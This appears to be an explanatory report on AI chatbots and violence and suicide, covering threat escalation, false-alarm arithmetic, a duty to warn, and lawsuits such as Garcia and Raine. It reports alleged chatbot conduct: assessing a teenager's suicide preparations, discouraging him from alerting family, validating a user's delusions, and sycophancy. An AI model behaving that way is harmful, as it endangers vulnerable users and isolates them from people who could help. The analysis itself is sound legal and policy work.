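Escalation means passing a conversation to human reviewers, a parent, an emergency contact or the police. A classifier first has to distinguish a plan from a thriller, a history essay or a passing burst of anger, and it does this better when it has more conversation to analyse. Tests by Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media and technology for children, suggest that this can make detection slow. *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (Megaw, 2026) reports that parents were alerted about test accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation, but that more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's at first produced no alerts. The chatbot encouraged the supposed 13-year-old to talk to a trusted adult in response to 94% of the 201 test messages that called for crisis help, but this left it to the child to tell the adult.

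Next, someone has to read the conversation. Reviewers can follow a story over several weeks and notice when a character is given a real person's name. But they have only the text to go on, can't ask the user questions, and are often in a different country. If they restore an account by mistake, they also have no easy way to find out later.

The threshold for warning the police combines how likely the violence is, how serious it would be and how soon it might happen. OpenAI's published rule covers harm to others, so it would not have applied to Adam Raine or Joshua Enneking. Dropping the requirement that violence be imminent would lead to police reports about more people like Van Rootselaar, and about many who fantasise about violence for months but never hurt anyone.

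Choosing whom to tell is hard. A parent usually knows the user best and can act the same evening, but in Prestatyn, Massachusetts and Tumbler Ridge a parent was among the dead. A message to the mother would have warned a potential victim, but the danger to her is also a reason to tell someone else. Police can look for weapons and check on other people in the house, but their arrival can also be dangerous, as it was for Alex Taylor.

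### Why most alarms would be false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack this year. The detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users.

The detector finds 90 of the 100 planners, but it also wrongly flags 0.01% of roughly 1.2 billion people, or about 120,000. Only about one alarm in 1,330 is therefore correct. If the company sent every alarm straight to the police, officers would question more than a thousand harmless people for each planner and would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

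If human reviewers then checked the alarms, recognising 90% of the real planners and wrongly passing on 1% of the harmless users, the police would receive 81 correct reports and 1,200 false ones, or about one correct report in 16. At ten minutes each, reading all the alarms would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about ten people. More careful reading would cost more, but a company of this size could afford it.

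Suppose that with a higher threshold, the detector raises false alarms on only one user in 100,000 but catches only 60 of the planners.

| Arrangement | Planners reported | Harmless users reported | Correct reports | Planners missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,330 | 10 |
| Detector, then review | 81 | 1,200 | 1 in 16 | 19 |
| Stricter detector alone | 60 | 12,000 | 1 in 200 | 40 |
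| Stricter detector, then review | 54 | 120 | 1 in 3 | 46 |

The stricter detector with review looks best if the aim is to spare harmless people, but it misses nearly half the planners. The looser detector with review finds 27 more planners but also produces 1,080 more false reports. The better choice depends on what a false report does to someone and how often the police can stop a planner they know about. If they stopped one in ten, the 81 correct reports would prevent about eight attacks.

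The example overstates the accuracy of human review because it assumes that a reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A violent novel that sets off the software may well alarm a person too. The example may also overstate the number of errors, since it counts everyone who isn't planning an attack. Some of those 120,000 would be people in serious distress who need help, though not from the police.

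The arithmetic is a strong argument against automatically reporting thousands of alerts that nobody has read, but it is a much weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. By then, employees had read Van Rootselaar's messages, and several thought the police should know.

### The case for a duty to warn

Therapists in much of the United States already work under a rule of this kind. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient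 poses a serious threat to another person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. States have since adopted different versions of the rule, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

The reasoning applies fairly well to a company whose staff have read a threat. They know something the potential victim doesn't, a call takes little effort, and the harm may be irreversible. The company also has the user's exact words, which are a better record than a therapist's memory. OpenAI already reports some users, so the dispute is about who sets the threshold for reporting and who is responsible for a bad decision. The company currently sets the threshold, and lawsuits filed after deaths are testing who is responsible.

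The comparison between reviewers and therapists is weakest on their relationship with the person they are assessing. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what they mean, and can arrange another appointment or a hospital bed. A reviewer at OpenAI has none of these advantages and is dealing with one of a vast number of strangers. Clinicians are not especially good at predicting violence, and it would be unreasonable to expect a reviewer to do as well as they do.

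A duty could allow for this by starting only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible threat to real people. But a company could then avoid the duty by not looking for threats. The Californian rule addresses the same problem by covering threats a therapist should have identified as well as those they did identify. A chatbot law would need something similar, such as a minimum standard of monitoring, which raises the main objection to such a duty.

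### Objections

Monitoring for threats means scanning everyone's private conversations, though almost no users threaten anybody. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes they have suffered. Software that only scores messages intrudes less than an employee who reads them, but an employee reads each conversation the software flags, and a legal duty to warn the police would push companies to set a low threshold for flagging. A company that can be sued for failing to report a threat but not for a mistaken report will report too much. Legal protection for reports made in good faith would make this worse unless the law also penalised careless reports.

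OpenAI says it is cautious about contacting the police because unexpected visits from officers can distress people. It has an interest in saying so, since restraint also spares it work and embarrassment, but the concern is real. The people wrongly reported would disproportionately include writers, people horrified by their own intrusive violent thoughts, and people with psychosis, whose delusions a police visit may seem to confirm. Sending borderline cases to a crisis team that includes a clinician, where one exists, would reduce the danger.

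Users may also stop confiding in chatbots. Someone frightened by their own thoughts might say nothing, or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, and would then lose any good advice as well as any bad. The suicide cases offer mixed evidence. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she hid from her therapist, whereas Joshua Enneking allegedly disclosed his plan in the hope of getting help. Neither threatened anyone else, so their cases are only a rough guide to how people planning violence would behave.

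Secrecy about the existing system makes the disagreement harder to resolve. OpenAI could publish how many accounts its reviewers examine, how many they refer to the police, and in how many of those cases the police find a real threat. Those numbers would replace most of the invented ones above without identifying any user.

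## What have courts decided so far?

No jury has decided whether a chatbot company is liable for a suicide or a killing. As of early December 2026, courts had ruled only on preliminary questions, such as whether a lawsuit could go ahead and in which court. The judges in the cases of Jaswant Singh Chail and Samuel Whittemore made findings about the men's states of mind, not about the responsibility of Replika or OpenAI. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco did not yet know whether the company could be held legally responsible.

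The number of lawsuits has grown quickly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product liability suits by 7 November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The number of suits doesn't match the number of deaths, because the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone has led to 37 suits by victims and witnesses, and some plaintiffs in other cases are suing over harm to themselves.

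### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google on claims including product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. All of them asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025, Conway granted part of their request but let the case proceed.

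A judge deciding such a motion assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. So when Conway writes that Setzer became addicted to the app within a couple of months, she is repeating an allegation from Garcia's complaint, not making a finding.

One dispute was over whether Character.AI is a product. Under strict liability, people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The rule generally doesn't cover services. Character Technologies said its chatbot was a service, but Conway treated it as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*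 (2025) notes that the app counts as a product only if the defect lies in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it.

The line between design and expression would have been hard to draw at trial. The lack of any way to alert a parent is plainly a matter of design. But the Daenerys chatbot's last reply to Setzer could count as expression or as the result of a design that kept it in character when a user hinted at death.

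The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but the company also had to show that its characters' messages were speech. It compared them to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech too. At this stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that they were.

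The judge left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, and the defendants could have raised the question again with a better argument. Some accounts overstate her decision. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, writes in its summary that the judge ruled that the outputs are not protected speech, and Psychiatric Times describes the ruling in similar terms.

Free-speech advocates thought the judge should have decided whether chatbot output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from FIRE, a group that litigates for free expression, calls her analysis cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the possibility that chatbot replies aren't speech surprising and unfortunate. Their objection is reasonable. People's right to read something doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote it, and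 if chatbot output had no protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise it. But protecting the output wouldn't have ended Garcia's case, since the First Amendment doesn't cover every kind of speech, and a missing parental alert is hard to describe as speech.

### Can Google and the founders be sued too?

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case on two grounds. First, a company that supplies a component can be liable if it plays a substantial part in building that component into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Second, Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing power without which the app would not exist. An allegation that Character.AI merely used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

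The other ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of LaMDA, the model she says Character.AI was built on. If other courts adopt that reasoning, companies that supply models or computing power to chatbot makers could also face claims, at least where they tailor the service to one customer and know of a specific danger.

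The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, objected that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia replied that they had dominated the company and misused its corporate form, so the court should treat it as their alter ego. Conway postponed the decision, giving Garcia time to gather evidence on this and letting the founders renew their objection after 90 days. She did not consider whether either man had personally done anything wrong. The Tech Justice Law Project wrongly presents this as a ruling that the court had jurisdiction over the founders.

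The same question now arises for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who is a defendant in many of the California cases. Altman lives in California, so the court probably has power over him. The parties will probably argue about whether he personally took part in the decisions the families blame.

### What the settlement leaves unknown

A defendant in federal court needs permission to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The Florida court denied that permission in July 2025, so no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

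On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them" (quoted in AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). Clare Duffy reported for CNN that the settlement covered both founders as well as the two companies, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve them.

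The families may well have been right to settle. A trial would have exposed their children's most private messages to strangers, and Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy nine months after the settlement, so a family that won a verdict might have struggled to collect. But the public lost a good deal, because no judge or jury will now decide whether the app contributed to Setzer's death, and most of his chat logs remain private, as does whatever Google's staff knew. Conway's ruling still stands, but other courts don't have to follow it.

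The settlement doesn't show that the families' claims were true either. Companies settle when they expect to lose, but they sometimes also settle weak claims to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial. Outsiders who haven't seen the terms can't tell which happened here.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects websites from liability for material that other people post on them. Social media companies have often used it to defeat lawsuits. The Garcia ruling doesn't settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots, because the defendants relied mainly on arguments about speech and products. National Law Review predicts that AI companies will invoke the law and that plaintiffs will respond that they are suing over design rather than published content.

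The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument. OpenAI's own model wrote ChatGPT's reply telling Michael Lines that he wasn't delusional, so the company was not passing on another user's message. OpenAI could argue that a model builds its replies from other people's text, but human authors also do this to some extent.

Section 230 is a more plausible defence for characters that users created on Character.AI. But Garcia alleged that even these characters relied mainly on the company's own programming and training data. If that is true, the company's model generated nearly everything that users read.

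### The coordinated cases in California

Most of the lawsuits over suicides that followed long use of ChatGPT are now before one judge. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve cases from four counties (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). They include the suits over Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Austin Gordon, Joe Ceccanti and Suzanne Adams. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all twelve as wrongful-death suits, but at least three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over harm to themselves.

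The suits are grouped in California as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. One judge manages the exchange of evidence and rules on questions the cases share. Each family keeps its own claim and must prove its own case, unlike in a class action. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected terabytes of data and the same defences in every suit. They also wanted to avoid conflicting rulings from different judges, but one unfavourable ruling could now hurt all the families at once.

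OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while Matthew Raine and Adams's estate opposed it, possibly because of the delay. The Raines had sued months before the others, and Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over. Until then, nobody could file motions over evidence or challenge the complaints. OpenAI had already asked for a pause, and Murphy cancelled the hearing on that request because it was no longer needed.

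The order that created the proceeding "does not address merits", according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The case might still rewrite product liability law for AI, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts it will.

By August Judge Ethan Schulman had taken charge of the cases. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), he appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, and threatened to restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI. The number of cases had reportedly grown to 33 by December. No trial date appears to be public.

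One of the main questions for Schulman, as for Conway, is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", even though the proceeding's official title refers to product liability. National Law Review compares earlier rulings on social media, which took different approaches. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service. The same year a federal judge in California declined to classify whole platforms and considered whether each disputed feature was a product. That approach would suit ChatGPT, because a court could consider its saved memory or parental alerts separately from the wording of its replies.

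Even if ChatGPT is a product, the families may have trouble identifying the defect. Nobody programs a chatbot's replies line by line, and National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses certain words. This makes it hard to find a fault inside the model. But plaintiffs in design cases often propose a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used, and the families could much more easily propose a safeguard around the model, such as sending a conversation to a human reviewer after repeated self-harm flags.

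### A federal suit over the same conversations

Stein-Erik Soelberg's conversations with ChatGPT are at issue in two courts. His mother's estate is suing in California state court, and his own estate is suing in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets a federal court stand aside in exceptional circumstances when a state court is handling a very similar case.

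On 13 April 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the federal case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he found that the state case might not resolve everything in the federal one. One case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg killing his mother, and the other whether it contributed to his suicide. A claim that OpenAI failed to warn users depends on which dangers it knew about, and it might have known more about the risk of suicide than about the risk to other people, or the reverse. Seeborg also wrote that OpenAI's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by treating the doctrine as a command.

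OpenAI also argued that the family was shopping for a favourable court and could recover damages twice for the same events. Seeborg rejected this too, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The objection has some merit, since two courts could reach inconsistent conclusions about the same messages. But the ruling lets a second set of lawyers demand the full logs, which Adams's estate says OpenAI has withheld.

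### The suits over attacks

The lawsuits over attacks raise the question of what a company owes to people who never used its chatbot, which hardly comes up in the suicide cases. A woman suing in federal court in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

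OpenAI would find it much harder to use the first part of that defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its staff had read some of the attacker's messages and discussed calling the police. So a win in Florida would not necessarily help OpenAI there. OPB reports that the thirty Tumbler Ridge suits filed in September are in federal court in San Francisco and name Altman personally.

Google has also asked the court to dismiss the suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death, and no decision has become public either. Gemini's referrals to a crisis line could be important at trial, but they may not help Google much at this stage, because the judge has to accept the family's version of disputed facts.

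### How the states' lawsuits differ

State governments began suing in January 2026, and most of their suits rely on laws against deceiving consumers.

| Who sued | When | Defendants | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | January 2026 | Character Technologies | Deceptive practices; explicit and manipulative exchanges with minors |
| Florida | June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Much the same concerns as in the October suits |
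| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October 2026 | OpenAI | False claims of safety; use of children's data |
| Oregon | 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | Weak age checks and parental controls |

A family suing for wrongful death has to show that the company's conduct caused a particular death, and any money goes to the family or the estate. A state suing for deception has to show that the company misled the public, but it usually doesn't need to prove that anyone died as a result. It can seek a penalty for each violation and an order to change the product or its advertising. Its most useful evidence is likely to be promises, age ratings and internal warnings, whereas a family would start with the chat log. Some private suits make both kinds of claim. Garcia, for example, also sued under Florida's law against deceptive practices.

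Psychiatric Times describes two verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 that differed widely in size. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in a personal injury case over the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube. In New Mexico, Meta lost to the state attorney general and had to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection law by hiding risks to children. The article presents both as victories over "Big AI", but neither case was about a chatbot.

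The eight October suits follow the same plan. Bernard and Hendrix found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, though each state sued in its own courts. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI misled parents in particular, partly by rating its app as suitable from age 12 or 13, and that it broke a pledge about spending on safety research. They also cite sycophancy, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and AI agents that break into computers. Because each complaint covers so much, a state could win without any court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a suicide.

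OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It may also argue that calling a product safe is an opinion, not a factual claim. That argument would be weaker against the allegation about age ratings, because a rating gives parents specific information. Nine state courts, including Florida's, are now considering much the same claims and could rule differently from one another.

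Character Technologies has since gone bankrupt, which complicates Kentucky's case. Bankruptcy normally freezes private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually continue to enforce its consumer laws. However, Kentucky would probably have to wait with the other creditors to collect a penalty.

### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI by 1 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The lawyer Gary Rinkerman (2026) treats the investigation and Florida's civil suit as a test of whether companies can be criminally liable for what their chatbots produce. No charges appear to have followed.

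A criminal case would be harder to win than the civil suit because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including, for most serious crimes, what the defendant knew or intended. Psychiatric Times mentions a possible precedent, the 2017 Massachusetts conviction of a young woman for involuntary manslaughter after she encouraged a friend to kill himself. But she was a person who knew what her friend was planning, and a program can't stand trial. Prosecutors would have to show what OpenAI or its employees knew or recklessly ignored.

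That may be difficult for the Florida State University shooting, which prompted the investigation, because no public evidence so far shows that an OpenAI employee read the accused man's messages beforehand. Employees did read Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages before the Tumbler Ridge attack, but it happened in Canada, outside the Florida prosecutors' jurisdiction.

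## How is causation argued in a particular death?

A family that sues over a death has to prove specific causation, which means the company's conduct helped cause that particular death. Showing that chatbots can be dangerous in general isn't enough. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to turn on causation, and the outcome to depend heavily on the facts of each case. Adam Raine's case is the best illustration because his family and OpenAI have both filed detailed accounts.

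### The tests a jury would apply

The simplest test is but-for cause, under which something caused a death if the death would not have happened without it. In a lawsuit over a faulty product, the comparison is with the same product without the fault. So Adam's parents have to prove only that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded as a properly designed chatbot would, not that he would have been better off without ChatGPT.

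California juries apply a slightly different test, deciding whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), which Ayanian cites, a 12-year-old boy drowned while in the care of a friend's parents. A jury found the friend's parents careless but, after an instruction about "proximate cause", decided that their carelessness hadn't caused the death. The state's Supreme Court held that the wording confused jurors and that the substantial factor test should replace it.

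Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause, so OpenAI can't win merely by showing that Adam was depressed. However, conduct must usually also pass the but-for test, meaning it doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

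The family must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeals court held that a family can't recover if the patient would probably have died even with proper care. If courts applied that rule to suicide, a family would lose even if a better reply would have given the person a 40% chance of surviving. Nobody can calculate such a figure for Adam. His parents can argue that he would probably have lived, since most people who survive a suicide attempt don't later die by suicide. OpenAI can respond that he had allegedly made four attempts in two weeks.

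Liability also depends on foreseeability: a defendant is generally liable only for the kind of harm it should have expected. A later act that was sufficiently unexpected can be a superseding cause, which means the defendant is not legally responsible for the harm. When the later act is a third party's, California's standard instruction requires the defendant to prove that the act was highly unusual, that there was no reason to expect it, and that it led to a different kind of harm from the one the defendant's conduct made likely.

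### Does a suicide break the chain?

Courts traditionally treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation between a defendant's conduct and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the railway wasn't liable for his death, because his own act had caused it and nobody would naturally expect a collision to lead to suicide.

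There are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant can be liable for a suicide if the carelessness caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse. If the person understood the act and could have stopped, the suicide breaks the chain of causation. The court also held that a defendant who deliberately causes serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person could have resisted.

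Another exception covers those responsible for someone's care, such as hospitals and jails. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), a hospital had admitted a man after a suicide attempt and put him in an unsecured room. California's Supreme Court allowed his family's claim because part of the hospital's job was to prevent another attempt.

The irresistible impulse exception fits the delusion cases better than Adam's. OpenAI could argue that he was still able to decide, because he hesitated, made plans and chose a date months away. The exception for carers is also uncertain. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI could argue that it has no greater duty to its chatbot's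 users than a pastor has to the people he counsels.

But the pastors were accused of doing too little, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse by discouraging Adam from leaving a sign for his family and by assessing his preparations. Ordinary negligence law covers harmful acts even when there is no special relationship. The family can also argue that OpenAI's safeguards for suicidal users were meant to prevent exactly this danger, so the company will have trouble calling a suicide unforeseeable.

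### The family's argument

In the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI made design choices that led to harmful replies, that these replies changed Adam, and that the change led to his death.

They base their argument about the design choices partly on how OpenAI launched GPT-4o. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing, cutting months of planned evaluation to a week. OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". The shortened testing makes the company look reckless, but a longer review by that team might not have included a depressed teenager's conversations, because the team assesses catastrophic risks.

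The test scores are more relevant. GPT-4o had a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but scored 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The two sets of tests may have differed in other ways, but testing longer conversations earlier would probably have revealed the problem. OpenAI published the lower score with GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so it is stronger evidence that the company could have found the problem than that it knew about it.

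The family also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI was describing an update it released about two weeks after Adam's death.

The second link is between the design and the replies. The family says ChatGPT's replies followed OpenAI's pattern of acknowledging the feeling, offering reassurance and continuing the conversation, and many of them do. But the February 2025 rules also required ChatGPT not to "encourage or enable self-harm", and the worst replies appear to break that rule. This makes it harder to blame the change in the rules, but it doesn't help OpenAI much, because a product that breaks its maker's safety rules is easy to describe as defective.

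The dates also complicate the causal argument. The family alleges that ChatGPT was already giving Adam information about methods in January, so the February change can't explain how that began. The earlier change, in May 2024, came before he started using ChatGPT regularly, so his chats probably can't show how he would have fared under the old rule.

The family cites ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books as evidence that a safer design existed. OpenAI could have made it refuse to discuss suicide in the same way, but that would have blocked its helpful replies too. A request for a whole book is also much easier to recognise than a suicidal message.

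Adam's parents cite his growing use of ChatGPT as evidence that it changed him, but worsening depression could also explain that use. ChatGPT's replies are better evidence. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see." In late March he told it that nobody else knew about his attempts. The family's argument would be stronger if they could show that he followed ChatGPT's advice not to leave a sign in his room, but they don't say what he did next.

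The argument that ChatGPT contributed to his death depends mainly on his last night. A few hours before he died, ChatGPT allegedly helped him take alcohol from his parents without waking them, and then it assessed the photograph of his preparations. He had told it he planned to die in August, but he died nearly four months earlier, which suggests that something about that night mattered and that a different response might have got him through it. But he had also attempted suicide several times in the preceding weeks, so his plan to wait until August may never have protected him much.

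### The claim that OpenAI should have warned people

Selling a product without a warning can be unlawful even if the product is well designed. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI knew, or could have known, that users might become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. They quote Altman saying that teenagers use it "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet." They argue that a warning would have led them to supervise Adam's use and made him more sceptical of what he read. In their view, the hotline messages did some harm because they made the product look safe.

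It is hard to prove that someone would have read a warning and acted on it. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), a widow argued that the maker of an antidepressant should have warned of a suicide risk. A federal appeals court ruled against her because her husband's doctor hadn't read the warnings the company gave, so a better one probably wouldn't have changed anything. The Raines can testify about what they would have done, but a jury may suspect that hindsight has influenced their testimony. Parents probably wouldn't have read a line in the terms of use, but they would more plausibly have read and acted on a prominent message sent to them when their teenager signed up, especially for a product that families thought of as a homework tool.

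### Laws against aiding suicide

California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person's suicide. The Raines use this law in their claim of unfair business practices, which can lead to a court order or a refund but not to damages for a death. The plaintiffs' memorandum included with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists four suits, over the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, that instead use the law to claim negligence per se. Under that doctrine, a court presumes that someone who broke a safety law was careless. Shamblin's family also relies on the law against manslaughter. With the presumption, these families would not have to argue over what a reasonable company would have done, but they would still have to prove that the violation caused the death.

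The families' main obstacle is the word "deliberately", which requires them to show what OpenAI or its employees intended. The Raines' lawyers argue that "every therapist, teacher, and human being would face criminal prosecution for the same conduct." This claim is probably too broad, but courts have punished people for urging someone to kill themselves.

The best-known example is *Commonwealth v. Carter*, the Massachusetts case that Psychiatric Times raised as a possible precedent. Michelle Carter, then 17, had spent weeks encouraging her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. When he became frightened and stopped during the attempt in 2014, she told him by phone to continue and did not call for help. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction two years later.

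*Carter* helps the families because the courts accepted that words can cause a suicide even though the person who died made the final choice. But the trial judge relied on Carter's phone call with Roy and her failure to get help, not on the weeks of earlier messages. In his view, Roy broke the chain of causation when he stopped, and Carter became responsible for what followed when she told him to continue. The closest parallel in Adam's published chats is when he wanted someone to find the sign and ChatGPT asked him not to leave it. That exchange took place two weeks before his death, and ChatGPT wasn't telling him to go ahead with an attempt.

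Free speech is a further problem. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal woman and encouraged strangers to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide but kept its ban on assisting it. California's law covers all three, so OpenAI could challenge parts of it on similar grounds. The replies that assessed Adam's preparations would be harder to defend this way than the sympathetic ones.

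### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's first defence is that Adam was suicidal before he used ChatGPT. According to Tech Digest, OpenAI also says the transcripts show that he had a history of depression and was taking a medicine known to intensify suicidal thoughts.

The family can reply that the law generally requires defendants to take people as they find them, and that OpenAI should have expected vulnerable users. He had also lived with these thoughts for about five years, so something made the last few months different. It could have been ChatGPT, or it could have been the medicine, if he had started it or changed the dose shortly before he got worse.

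OpenAI's second defence is that the chatbot referred him to help more than 100 times, a count that covers both "crisis resources and trusted individuals", according to Insurance Journal (2025). His parents call the crisis resources perfunctory and say that the instruction never to quit the conversation undermined them. The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI took some care. They also weaken any argument that he needed more referrals, because a few more probably wouldn't have saved him when a hundred didn't. The parents have a stronger argument that OpenAI should have used a different kind of safeguard, such as ending the conversation or alerting them.

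OpenAI also says that Adam found information about suicide elsewhere. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that ChatGPT gave him general facts, which he might have learned without it. The family can reply that a website wouldn't have responded to his photograph or his doubts, or told him to keep the matter between the two of them.

OpenAI's objection that the complaint takes quotations out of context is harder to judge without the full transcripts. But the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, which suggests that they aren't afraid of what most of the record shows.

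OpenAI's most criticised defence is that Adam broke its rules. The company argued in its filing that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to any harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm or bypassing safeguards, and told them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

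Edelson has the stronger argument. In California, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules about teenagers confiding in ChatGPT about suicide, so it could foresee that they would. A jury could still assign Adam a share of the fault and reduce the damages. OpenAI leaves room for that by saying his misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". The company also doubts the "extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to" his death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*. That is hard to reconcile with blaming his misuse, but defendants often plead alternative defenses.

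### Which facts would decide the Raine case

| Link | Family's best evidence | OpenAI's best evidence | Disputed fact that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice | Rule changes; lower score in longer tests | Rules still barred enabling self-harm | When OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long chats |
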